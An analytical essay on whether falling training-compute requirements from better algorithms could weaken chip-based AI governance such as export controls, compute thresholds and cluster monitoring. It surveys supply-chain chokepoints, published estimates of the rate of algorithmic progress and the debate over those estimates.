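# Could Software Efficiency Gains Make Hardware Chokepoints Irrelevant to AI Control?

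## How control of chips is meant to control AI

Compute governance is the attempt to influence who builds and uses artificial intelligence by controlling the hardware behind it. "Compute" means both the computing hardware and the operations it performs when someone trains or runs an AI model. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China, and the European Union and California attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for such measures, which rests on the premise that powerful AI needs a great deal of hardware of a kind that few companies can make. Better algorithms, better training data and faster code weaken that premise by letting developers reach the same result with fewer chips.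 At some point the savings could grow large enough that controlling chips no longer gives control of AI.

### Training a model and running one

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. To train the network, the developer feeds it an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The first stage of training, which takes the most computation, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were first built to draw images and can do many small calculations at once.

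Inference is the use of the finished model. The chips run a question through the weights, which stay fixed, and produce an answer. The weights are an ordinary file, so anyone who has them can copy them. A model is "open-weight" if its developer posts that file for anyone to download and run.

The usual unit for training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training costs about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and running the model costs about two FLOP per weight for each token it processes or produces. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

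- Training: 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Writing a 1,000-token answer: 2 × 10^11 × 10^3 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP.

Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. If a program achieves 40 percent of that peak (its "utilisation"), one H100 would need about 700 years for the training run, and 3,000 would need about three months. One H100 would do the arithmetic for the answer in half a second.

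In practice, memory limits running a single copy of a model more than arithmetic does, because the model's weights have to fit on the chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the largest open-weight models at around one terabyte. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists Nvidia's B300 with 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so four of them can hold such a model with a little room left for working data. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, and much of this subject depends on that difference.

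That comparison is for one copy of a model. Serving millions of users takes thousands of chips in data centres. Sastry and colleagues report that most AI compute already goes to inference, and Amazon's cloud business put inference's share of its own workload at 90 percent.

### Where the supply chain narrows

Chipmaking begins with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Chip factories, or fabs, use those machines to make the logic dies that do the calculating. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC runs nearly all the leading-edge capacity. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the logic and supply data fast enough to keep the calculations running. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory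 on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nvidia, which owns no leading-edge fab, usually designs the whole chip, and most of the finished chips go to a handful of American companies with very large data centres, the "hyperscalers".

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market shares for most of these steps. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) has newer figures for memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates who owns the chips.

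| Step | Who dominates it | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Akimitsu |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication | Taiwan, chiefly TSMC | 92% | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% (rounded) | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | Akimitsu |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | 86% | Akimitsu |
| Ownership of AI compute | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% together | Epoch AI |

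A hardware chokepoint is a step in the AI supply chain controlled by so few firms that a government can restrict it. Akimitsu compares the concentration of these steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure used by competition authorities. The index is the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares, and it reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. American agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Packaging scores 8,100 and EUV lithography about 10,000, while cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150. A government that wants to deal with few firms therefore does better with the makers of machines and components than with the makers of models.

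Memory and packaging are also attractive points of control because hardly anyone but AI companies needs them. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, while phones, computers and networking gear took much of the rest. The same four companies used nearly all the HBM made in the second half of 2025. The US government has already used this chokepoint. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new export controls effectively closed the Chinese market.

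It is unclear how long the concentration will last. In July, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported that China had begun producing its own immersion lithography machines, which use the older deep-ultraviolet light. China is further behind on EUV. The Shanghai startup Langdao Silex recently unveiled a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial version within three to five years, but the prototype's reported performance is far below what chipmakers need. The experts consulted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. Chinese firms have still made fairly advanced chips without EUV, though with some loss of efficiency, and by rated speed Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China. The chokepoint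 therefore limits how many good chips China can get but does not cut off its supply. Other countries also depend on China, which produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chipmaking, and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

### Why hardware is easier to govern than software

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute governable. It is *detectable* because a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs a large building and a grid connection, and draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. It is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips and multiply by their rated speed. Its production is also *concentrated*, as just described.

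Apart from chips, the ingredients of AI are mostly information, and so are the trained models they produce. Once someone publishes an algorithm, a dataset or a set of model weights, copies cost almost nothing and nobody can recall them. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

However, detecting a data centre is easier than finding out what it is used for. Satellite images can show the building, but most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, and only the operators can tell what their customers are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of checking the compute figures that developers report.

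All four are properties of chips, and efficiency gains don't change them. An H100 is as easy to count after someone discovers a better training algorithm as it was before. But the gains increase how much AI a given number of H100s can produce.

### The controls that governments have built or proposed

Export controls restrict who may buy the hardware. US rules issued in October 2022 and revised a year later barred the sale to China of chips above certain performance levels, along with advanced equipment and software for making them. The rules exempted consumer products such as gaming chips. The US government has since both tightened and loosened the limits. Ansari points out that such rules depend on abilities they do not provide: tracing a chip after its sale, spotting resale through third countries, and preventing a barred company from renting the same chips through a cloud provider.

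A training compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or bans apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. On the assumptions used above, the European threshold corresponds to roughly 3,200 H100s working for three months and the Californian one to 32,000. Neither law bans training above its threshold. Both use compute as a simple first filter for models that may deserve scrutiny, but as algorithms improve, a fixed threshold corresponds to more capable models each year.

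A third approach is to register or monitor large clusters. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required owners to report any cluster in a single data centre that had very fast internal networking and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, around 100,000 H100s by the measure used here. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips and identity checks on large cloud customers. Barnett describes a much stricter regime, in which states would ban training above a threshold, move every cluster over a certain size into monitored data centres, and let rival states verify the result.

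Such a plan also requires control of new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes tracking each chip from the fab to its installation in a controlled facility, and halting production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. According to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the existing supply chain makes this feasible, although China's domestic chip industry is a complication. Meters built into the chips would make monitoring more trustworthy, but they do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely another four years.

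Chips within reach of any of these measures, so that a government can restrict or monitor their sale, location or use, are "controlled compute".

### What chip control could aim at

Supporters of chip control have different aims. Some want to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and some want to stop anyone from running one. Much actual policy, especially the American export controls, aims to keep one country or group ahead of another. Efficiency gains affect each aim differently, so whether they make chip control irrelevant has to be judged separately for each.

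Chip controls can prevent the training of a dangerous model only as long as it takes more compute than any one actor can assemble outside the controls. Efficiency gains lower the amount needed, while smuggling and new fabs raise the amount available. Once the amount available reaches the amount needed, the controls have failed for that capability, no matter how many other chips are still monitored. In the extreme case Barnett describes, a single consumer GPU would be enough to train the model.

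Even now the margin may be thinner than the size of the industry suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites a very uncertain estimate that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s to China in 2024. Although the older A100 is slower than the H100, a single owner with all those chips in a well-run cluster could have completed a training run of about 10^26 FLOP in three months.

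Even without efficiency gains, preventing someone from running a model is much harder than preventing its training, because one copy needs only a few chips and the weights travel as a file. A state that deletes a dangerous model also cannot prove to other states that it has erased every copy. Barnett concludes that containment would mean monitoring even small clusters, perhaps at prohibitive cost, and that governments would do far better to prevent the training. Efficiency gains weaken control over running models further, as the hardware for one copy shrinks from a server towards a desktop machine. Chip controls still matter for large-scale use, because running a hundred thousand copies at once, or having one model reason at great length over a hard problem, takes a large cluster that a government can find.

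Keeping a lead depends on the ratio of one side's compute to the other's. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, which leaves out smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity that Chinese firms rent. The 100,000 smuggled chips that could defeat an attempt to deny training would barely change this ratio, because they amount to half a percent of the world stock, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. If both sides adopt the same better algorithm, each gets more from its chips and the ratio stays the same, though the weaker side gains capabilities it couldn't reach before. Efficiency gains would make chips irrelevant to this aim only if extra compute stopped giving a worthwhile advantage, or if the side with fewer chips found savings that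 the other could not copy.

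## How fast the compute needed for training is falling

The faster the compute needed to train a capability falls, the less time chip controls can keep it out of reach. Published estimates of the decline range from about 3× to about 60× a year. At 3×, a model that now takes 32,000 H100s three months to train could be trained in the same time on 320 H100s a little over four years from now. At 60×, this would be possible in just over one year.

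### Compute-equivalent gain and halving times

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines a new training method's "compute-equivalent gain" as the FLOP needed with the old method divided by the FLOP needed with the new one, at equal performance. With a gain of 3×, a run that used to take 9 × 10^24 FLOP takes 3 × 10^24.

The developer can also use the full 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a better model, one as good as the old method would have produced with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This larger number, the actual compute multiplied by the gain, is the model's "effective compute".

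Software progress is the growth of this gain over time. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it is C/g^t, and the halving time in months is

12 × ln 2 / ln g.

| Fall per year (g) | Halving time | Time for a 10^26 FLOP capability to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 2.6 years |
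| 10× | 3.6 months | 2.0 years |
| 20× | 2.8 months | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 1.1 years |

The formula assumes that a method cuts the compute needed for training by the same factor in small and large runs. Experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues have cast doubt on this assumption.

Researchers can measure the gain from a single improvement directly by training a small model with and without it, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* did with a cut-down version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Nobody has done this for every improvement at the size of today's largest models, so researchers estimate the yearly rate for the whole field from models already released. They need each model's release date, a measure of its capability and an estimate of its training compute, but developers often keep training compute secret.

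### Two ways of estimating the rate

The first way is to fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a known "scaling law" for language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants estimated from data. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year. The formula therefore treats a newer model as if it were larger and trained on more text. The growth rate of those factors gives the rate of progress.

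Based on the scores of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of English text, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a fall of a little under 3× a year. It is best read as a record of past progress, because it covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. The data also end before the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

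Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with performance on tests. Any one benchmark is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. When the two are equal the model should score 50 percent, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. They then assumed that

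capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k they looked at three families of Meta's open-weight Llama models, since the members of a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute would have to grow by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, to produce the same yearly improvement.

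That 6× estimate depends heavily on twelve Llama models. Using k from the first Llama family alone gives 5×, from the second 4×, and from the third 20×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Two alternative methods, also from 2025, gave central estimates of 20× and 10×.

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker also compared models within families in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They measured capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long those tasks take people, and estimated progress at about 3.5× a year.

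The second method needs less theory. The researcher picks a test score, finds the models that reached it, keeps those that used less training compute than any earlier one, and fits a line to their training compute over time. The slope gives the yearly fall. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this method to models released between 2023 and 2025. It measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

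Scher drew a separate line at every fifth point on the index. The slopes ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. Scher then averaged the slopes on a logarithmic scale, weighting each line by how much he trusted it, and got 57×, rounded to 60× in the title. Scher's overall guess was lower, at 20×, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×. The prices of running models had fallen more slowly than the steepest lines suggested, which Scher took as weak evidence for a lower rate.

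In February 2026 Anson Ho, the first author of both papers above, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was 10×, counting both pretraining and post-training, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×. He added that his estimate might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Method | Fall per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, with updated data) |
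| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | Statistical model | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, alternative | Regression | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, alternative | Direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines through the cheapest models | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× around a guess of 20× (80%) |
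| Ho, writing for Epoch AI, 2026 | Personal judgement from all of these | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The agreement in the table is weaker than it looks, because several of the estimates use the same compute figures from Epoch AI and many of the same models. Ho's review includes one comparison that requires little statistical modeling. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Based on how MMLU scores rise with compute, Ho calculated an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

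### Catching up and moving ahead

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Catch-up progress is how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Frontier progress is the improvement that leading developers get from better software on a fixed amount of compute. Scher set out to measure catch-up progress, while Ho and colleagues' main estimates are closer to frontier progress.

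The compute needed to match an existing capability probably falls faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier. The first developer to reach a capability may have used more compute than it needed to, and once it succeeds, everyone else knows that it can be done and often roughly how. Followers can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's review gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from with about 3 percent of the training compute, a more than thirtyfold reduction from one technique. But distillation only reduces the compute needed to reach what the stronger model can already do, so it helps followers a great deal but adds little to progress at the frontier.

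Catch-up progress is the rate that matters for the spread of dangerous capabilities. If a leading developer trains a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, a government needs to know how soon someone with a few hundred unmonitored chips could train an equivalent. The danger is the same whether that person had an original idea or copied one. The dollar cost of training falls faster than the compute needed, because chips improve too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in AI chip performance per dollar at 49 percent a year since 2023, so a 10× yearly fall in compute means roughly a 15× yearly fall in hardware cost.

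Researchers disagree about whether the estimates should include distilled models. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main calculation because they wanted to relate a model's capability to the compute used in its own final training run. Including them changed the result only from 6× to 5×. Scher kept them in, arguing that followers will use existing models to build new ones unless someone stops them.

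Scher's choice is better for capabilities that already exist and that outsiders can access, but it is much less suitable for an effective ban. If states stopped everyone from training a certain kind of model, a secret project would have no such model to distil and no published example to copy. It would have to make its own frontier progress with little compute, and the catch-up rates would overstate its speed. The same applies, to a lesser degree, if a developer builds such a model but gives outsiders no access to it or its outputs.

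### Objections to the estimates

The 2024 model assumes that all developers are equally efficient in any given year, which is plainly false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this assumption can bias the estimate of software progress up or down, because developers decide how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If those with the best methods also train on the most data, the regression attributes gains from the methods to the data, and the estimate is too low. If developers with weak methods compensate by using more data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45 percent a year, but the estimate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and quality of method was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5.

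Whitfill also found a sign that Ho and colleagues' estimate might be much too high. The exponent β in the scaling law describes how much extra data helps. Controlled experiments put it at around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04 from their historical data. Since β is in the denominator of the estimated rate of progress, a β nine times too small makes the exponential growth rate, though not the yearly multiple, nine times too large. Correcting this would reduce 3× a year to 3^(1/9), or about 1.13×, and lengthen the halving time from under eight months to nearly six years. At that rate, efficiency gains would hardly matter to chip controls for a decade or more.

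Whitfill called the factor of nine a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Still, Ho concedes in his review that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Differences between developers are less of a problem for the later estimates. The 2025 Rosetta Stone paper and Whitfill's paper with Snodin and Becker both measure the benefit of compute within a single model family, so these differences cannot distort that part of the calculation. The two papers estimate that the compute needed for training falls by 6× and 3.5× a year, respectively. Whitfill's later estimate is far above the 1.13× that the first-pass correction implies. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b also suggests that the compute needed falls severalfold each year.

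Newer models may also score higher partly because their training prepared them better for the tests. Developers tune models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions end up in training text. The Artificial Analysis index also includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. This makes old models look worse and progress look faster. Scher accepted the point but thought it reasonable to judge models by the tasks people now care about. Ho made only a small allowance for it because models that do better on benchmarks also tend to improve at other tasks. Neither could quantify the effect, and for a government worried about one particular skill, such as designing pathogens, a general index may overstate or understate progress.

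Post-training causes errors in both directions. An estimate based on pretraining loss misses the improvement that comes afterwards. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops Claude, recently published figures that show how large this improvement can be. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests, in addition to any gains from pretraining.

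The opposite error comes from post-training compute, which developers rarely disclose and Scher's figures mostly leave out. Scher believed that it was less than a tenth of pretraining compute for the great majority of the models, with exceptions such as xAI's Grok 4. That may have been fair for models up to 2025, but post-training compute has been growing, and an estimate that ignores that growth will exaggerate the savings.

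Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to use. Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B despite using one-eleventh of the training compute (7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 8.6 × 10^24), a reduction equivalent to more than 40× a year. But the newer model generated about 60 million tokens to answer the questions in the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher thought this mattered little because running a model through a single harmful task costs far less than a determined attacker can afford. A critic in the discussion of Scher's analysis replied that running costs do matter for most economically useful tasks.

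### How much a few models matter

The same critic's more basic objection was that some developers are thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using enormous amounts of compute. The critic named Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 as examples. If such a model is the first to reach a score, the trend line for that score starts far too high, and the next efficient model makes progress look much faster than it was. In Scher's data, Grok 3 was the first model to pass 45 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same mark about a week later with what Epoch AI estimates was much less compute. Nobody had discovered a tenfold improvement in that week, but the trend line at 45 points has a slope of 30,000× a year.

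When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but still considered the drop in the mean significant. Scher had also repeated the calculation with stricter and looser standards for which compute estimates to trust, and most versions gave between 10× and 100×. The median seems more reliable than the mean, and the 60× in the title seems to be the least reliable number in the analysis. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress.

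Missing models are another problem. OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but there was no good estimate of its compute. Including it could have made that line less steep. But overall, the critic expected that leaving out secretive developers' models would make progress look slower than it was.

The exchange ended with two forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later, the least compute used to train any model scoring 65 would be around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critic distrusted the method but still predicted a thirteenfold fall, to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80 percent range of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The critic also warned that this target would probably exaggerate true catch-up progress.

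The date has passed, but no published result appears to settle either forecast. Settling them would require compute estimates for the small models released since then, and those models' scores on the 2025 version of the index. Scher expected the index's mix of tests to change, and 65 points on a revised version could mean something quite different. For now, the forecasts are evidence only of what two informed people believed.

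### What developers have disclosed

Until recently, developers said very little about how much compute they used for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving by about 4× a year.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its record of pretraining loss in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities over the past few years, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run, even if it put no limit on the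 pace of its research. Kaplan still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all use it.

Ho and colleagues found that the reverse was true between 2012 and 2023, when growth in compute contributed more to better language models than software did. Kaplan gave no yearly rate, but the statement implies a rough lower limit. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in frontier training runs has grown 5× a year since 2020, so software must have multiplied effective compute by more than 5× a year to have contributed more. The limit would be lower if Anthropic's own training runs grew more slowly than the industry's, which is quite possible given how small they turned out to be.

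The 10^26 figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), but Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more. The figure covers only the final training of each model, not the research that led up to it. An outsider trying to repeat the result with 10^26 FLOP would also need Anthropic's methods.

Software progress shows signs of speeding up. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when AI research by AI makes overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI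 is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. Because the gains compound, doubling the pace of software progress alone would square its yearly factor, for example from 10× to 100×.

METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but the models' measured capabilities have not sped up as much. Researchers do not yet agree on why. The acceleration is happening inside a few companies with very large amounts of compute for experiments. It will help others catch up faster only as those companies' methods leak, or as others get AI researchers of similar quality.

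### A range to work with

A reasonable central estimate is that the training compute needed to match a capability somebody has already reached falls 10× a year. This is Anson Ho's best guess when post-training is included, and it lies between the 6× of the 2025 statistical model and Scher's median of 16×. A slow case of 3× fits the pretraining record and the estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and is the safer assumption for a project that has no stronger model to learn from. A fast case of 20× matches Scher's overall guess and the highest of Ho and colleagues' alternatives.

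At these rates, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years in the slow case, 10^24 in the central case and 2.5 × 10^23 in the fast case. Training it in three months would then take about 3,600, 320 or 80 H100s, respectively. A rate of 60× would reduce that to nine. On the evidence up to 2025, such a rate is unlikely to last for two years, but if AI is now speeding up its own development, governments should not rule it out in their planning.

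## Whether the savings themselves depend on large amounts of compute

A hidden project benefits fully from a 10× yearly saving in compute only if the saving is as large on its few hundred chips as on a large developer's hundred thousand. Some methods save proportionally more compute in large runs, and finding new methods also takes compute.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Ho and colleagues' rate of just under 3× a year compounds to a 22,000-fold saving in compute between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this saving with ablation experiments, which remove an improvement from a small model and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than 2× each. Together they saved 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate results would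 predict 21.7×. The experiments left out better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Including other researchers' estimates for these three brings the total to about 76×, roughly 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold saving.

Most of the missing saving seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The earlier standard was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer takes in a whole passage at once and compares each token directly with the earlier ones. The 7.9× figure comes from comparing a modern Transformer with an LSTM in runs of only about 10^15 FLOP. When Gundlach and colleagues set a lower target loss, which takes a larger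 run to reach, the LSTM needed 29× as much compute as the Transformer.

The savings from a new design depend on scale when its scaling line has a different slope from the old design's. A scaling line plots a design's loss, minus the part that no model can remove, against compute. With both axes logarithmic, it is nearly straight and slopes downwards. If the two lines are parallel, the new design saves the same factor of compute in every run. If the new line is steeper, the horizontal distance between them, which is the compute-equivalent gain, widens as runs get larger.

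Suppose the old design's loss falls with training compute C as C^(−0.05) and the new one's as C^(−0.07). To match the new design trained with compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^1.4 (0.07/0.05 = 1.4), so the efficiency gain grows as C^0.4. A gain of 10× at 10^17 FLOP then becomes 1,000× at 10^22 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues found a clear difference in slope between the LSTM and the Transformer, but almost none between a modern Transformer and one with components from 2017. They identified one other change that saves more in large runs, a new rule for dividing a training budget between more weights and more text. The earlier rule, published in 2020, put most of any extra compute into weights. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that weights and text should grow at the same rate. The two rules give similar results in small runs but different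 results in large ones.

Extending these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the size of a notable training run in 2023, gives a total saving of about 3,360×:

| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| 2020 rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything that saves the same factor at any size | 2.6× | 12% |

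Because the savings multiply, their shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, two changes account for 88 percent of the progress that the reconstruction explains. The explained progress is about 2.1× a year. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from data, many small innovations or errors in the slopes.

Those errors could be large. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the estimate extends the lines over about five orders of magnitude of compute. In the example above, changing the new design's exponent from 0.07 to 0.065 cuts the gain at 10^22 FLOP from 1,000× to about 320×. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent either way and found that the total saving is sensitive to it, although the same two changes still explained most of the saving. An earlier version of their paper put the total at 6,930×. They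 also note that researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than theirs. The evidence that the gain depends on scale looks stronger than the evidence for its size, since Droppo and Elibol had already found in 2021 that Transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech.

A gain that grows with scale can also be mistaken for a stream of new discoveries. The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1× a year, so the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM has grown every year, even when nobody improved the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency rises 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers. If governments froze the size of training runs, this part of the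 measured progress would stop.

The scales described as small in this research are well below what a small group can now reach, which matters for chip controls. Gundlach and colleagues write that at 10^16 FLOP algorithms may have improved only 20× in a decade, less than hardware did. One H100 at 40 percent utilisation does 10^16 FLOP in 25 seconds. Four of them do 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in about three months, so even a tiny group can now get nearly all of the 3,360× gain. The important question for chip controls is whether the gains from newer methods also grow with compute between about 10^23 FLOP, which a hidden project might manage, and the 10^26 FLOP or more of a large developer. The experiments cannot settle this because they cover nothing invented after 2023. If a new method had the slopes in the example, a project with a hundredth of the leader's compute would get about a sixth of the leader's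 gain. If efficiency improves 10× a year, that would delay the project by roughly ten months.

Small training runs have also become much faster by at least one measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

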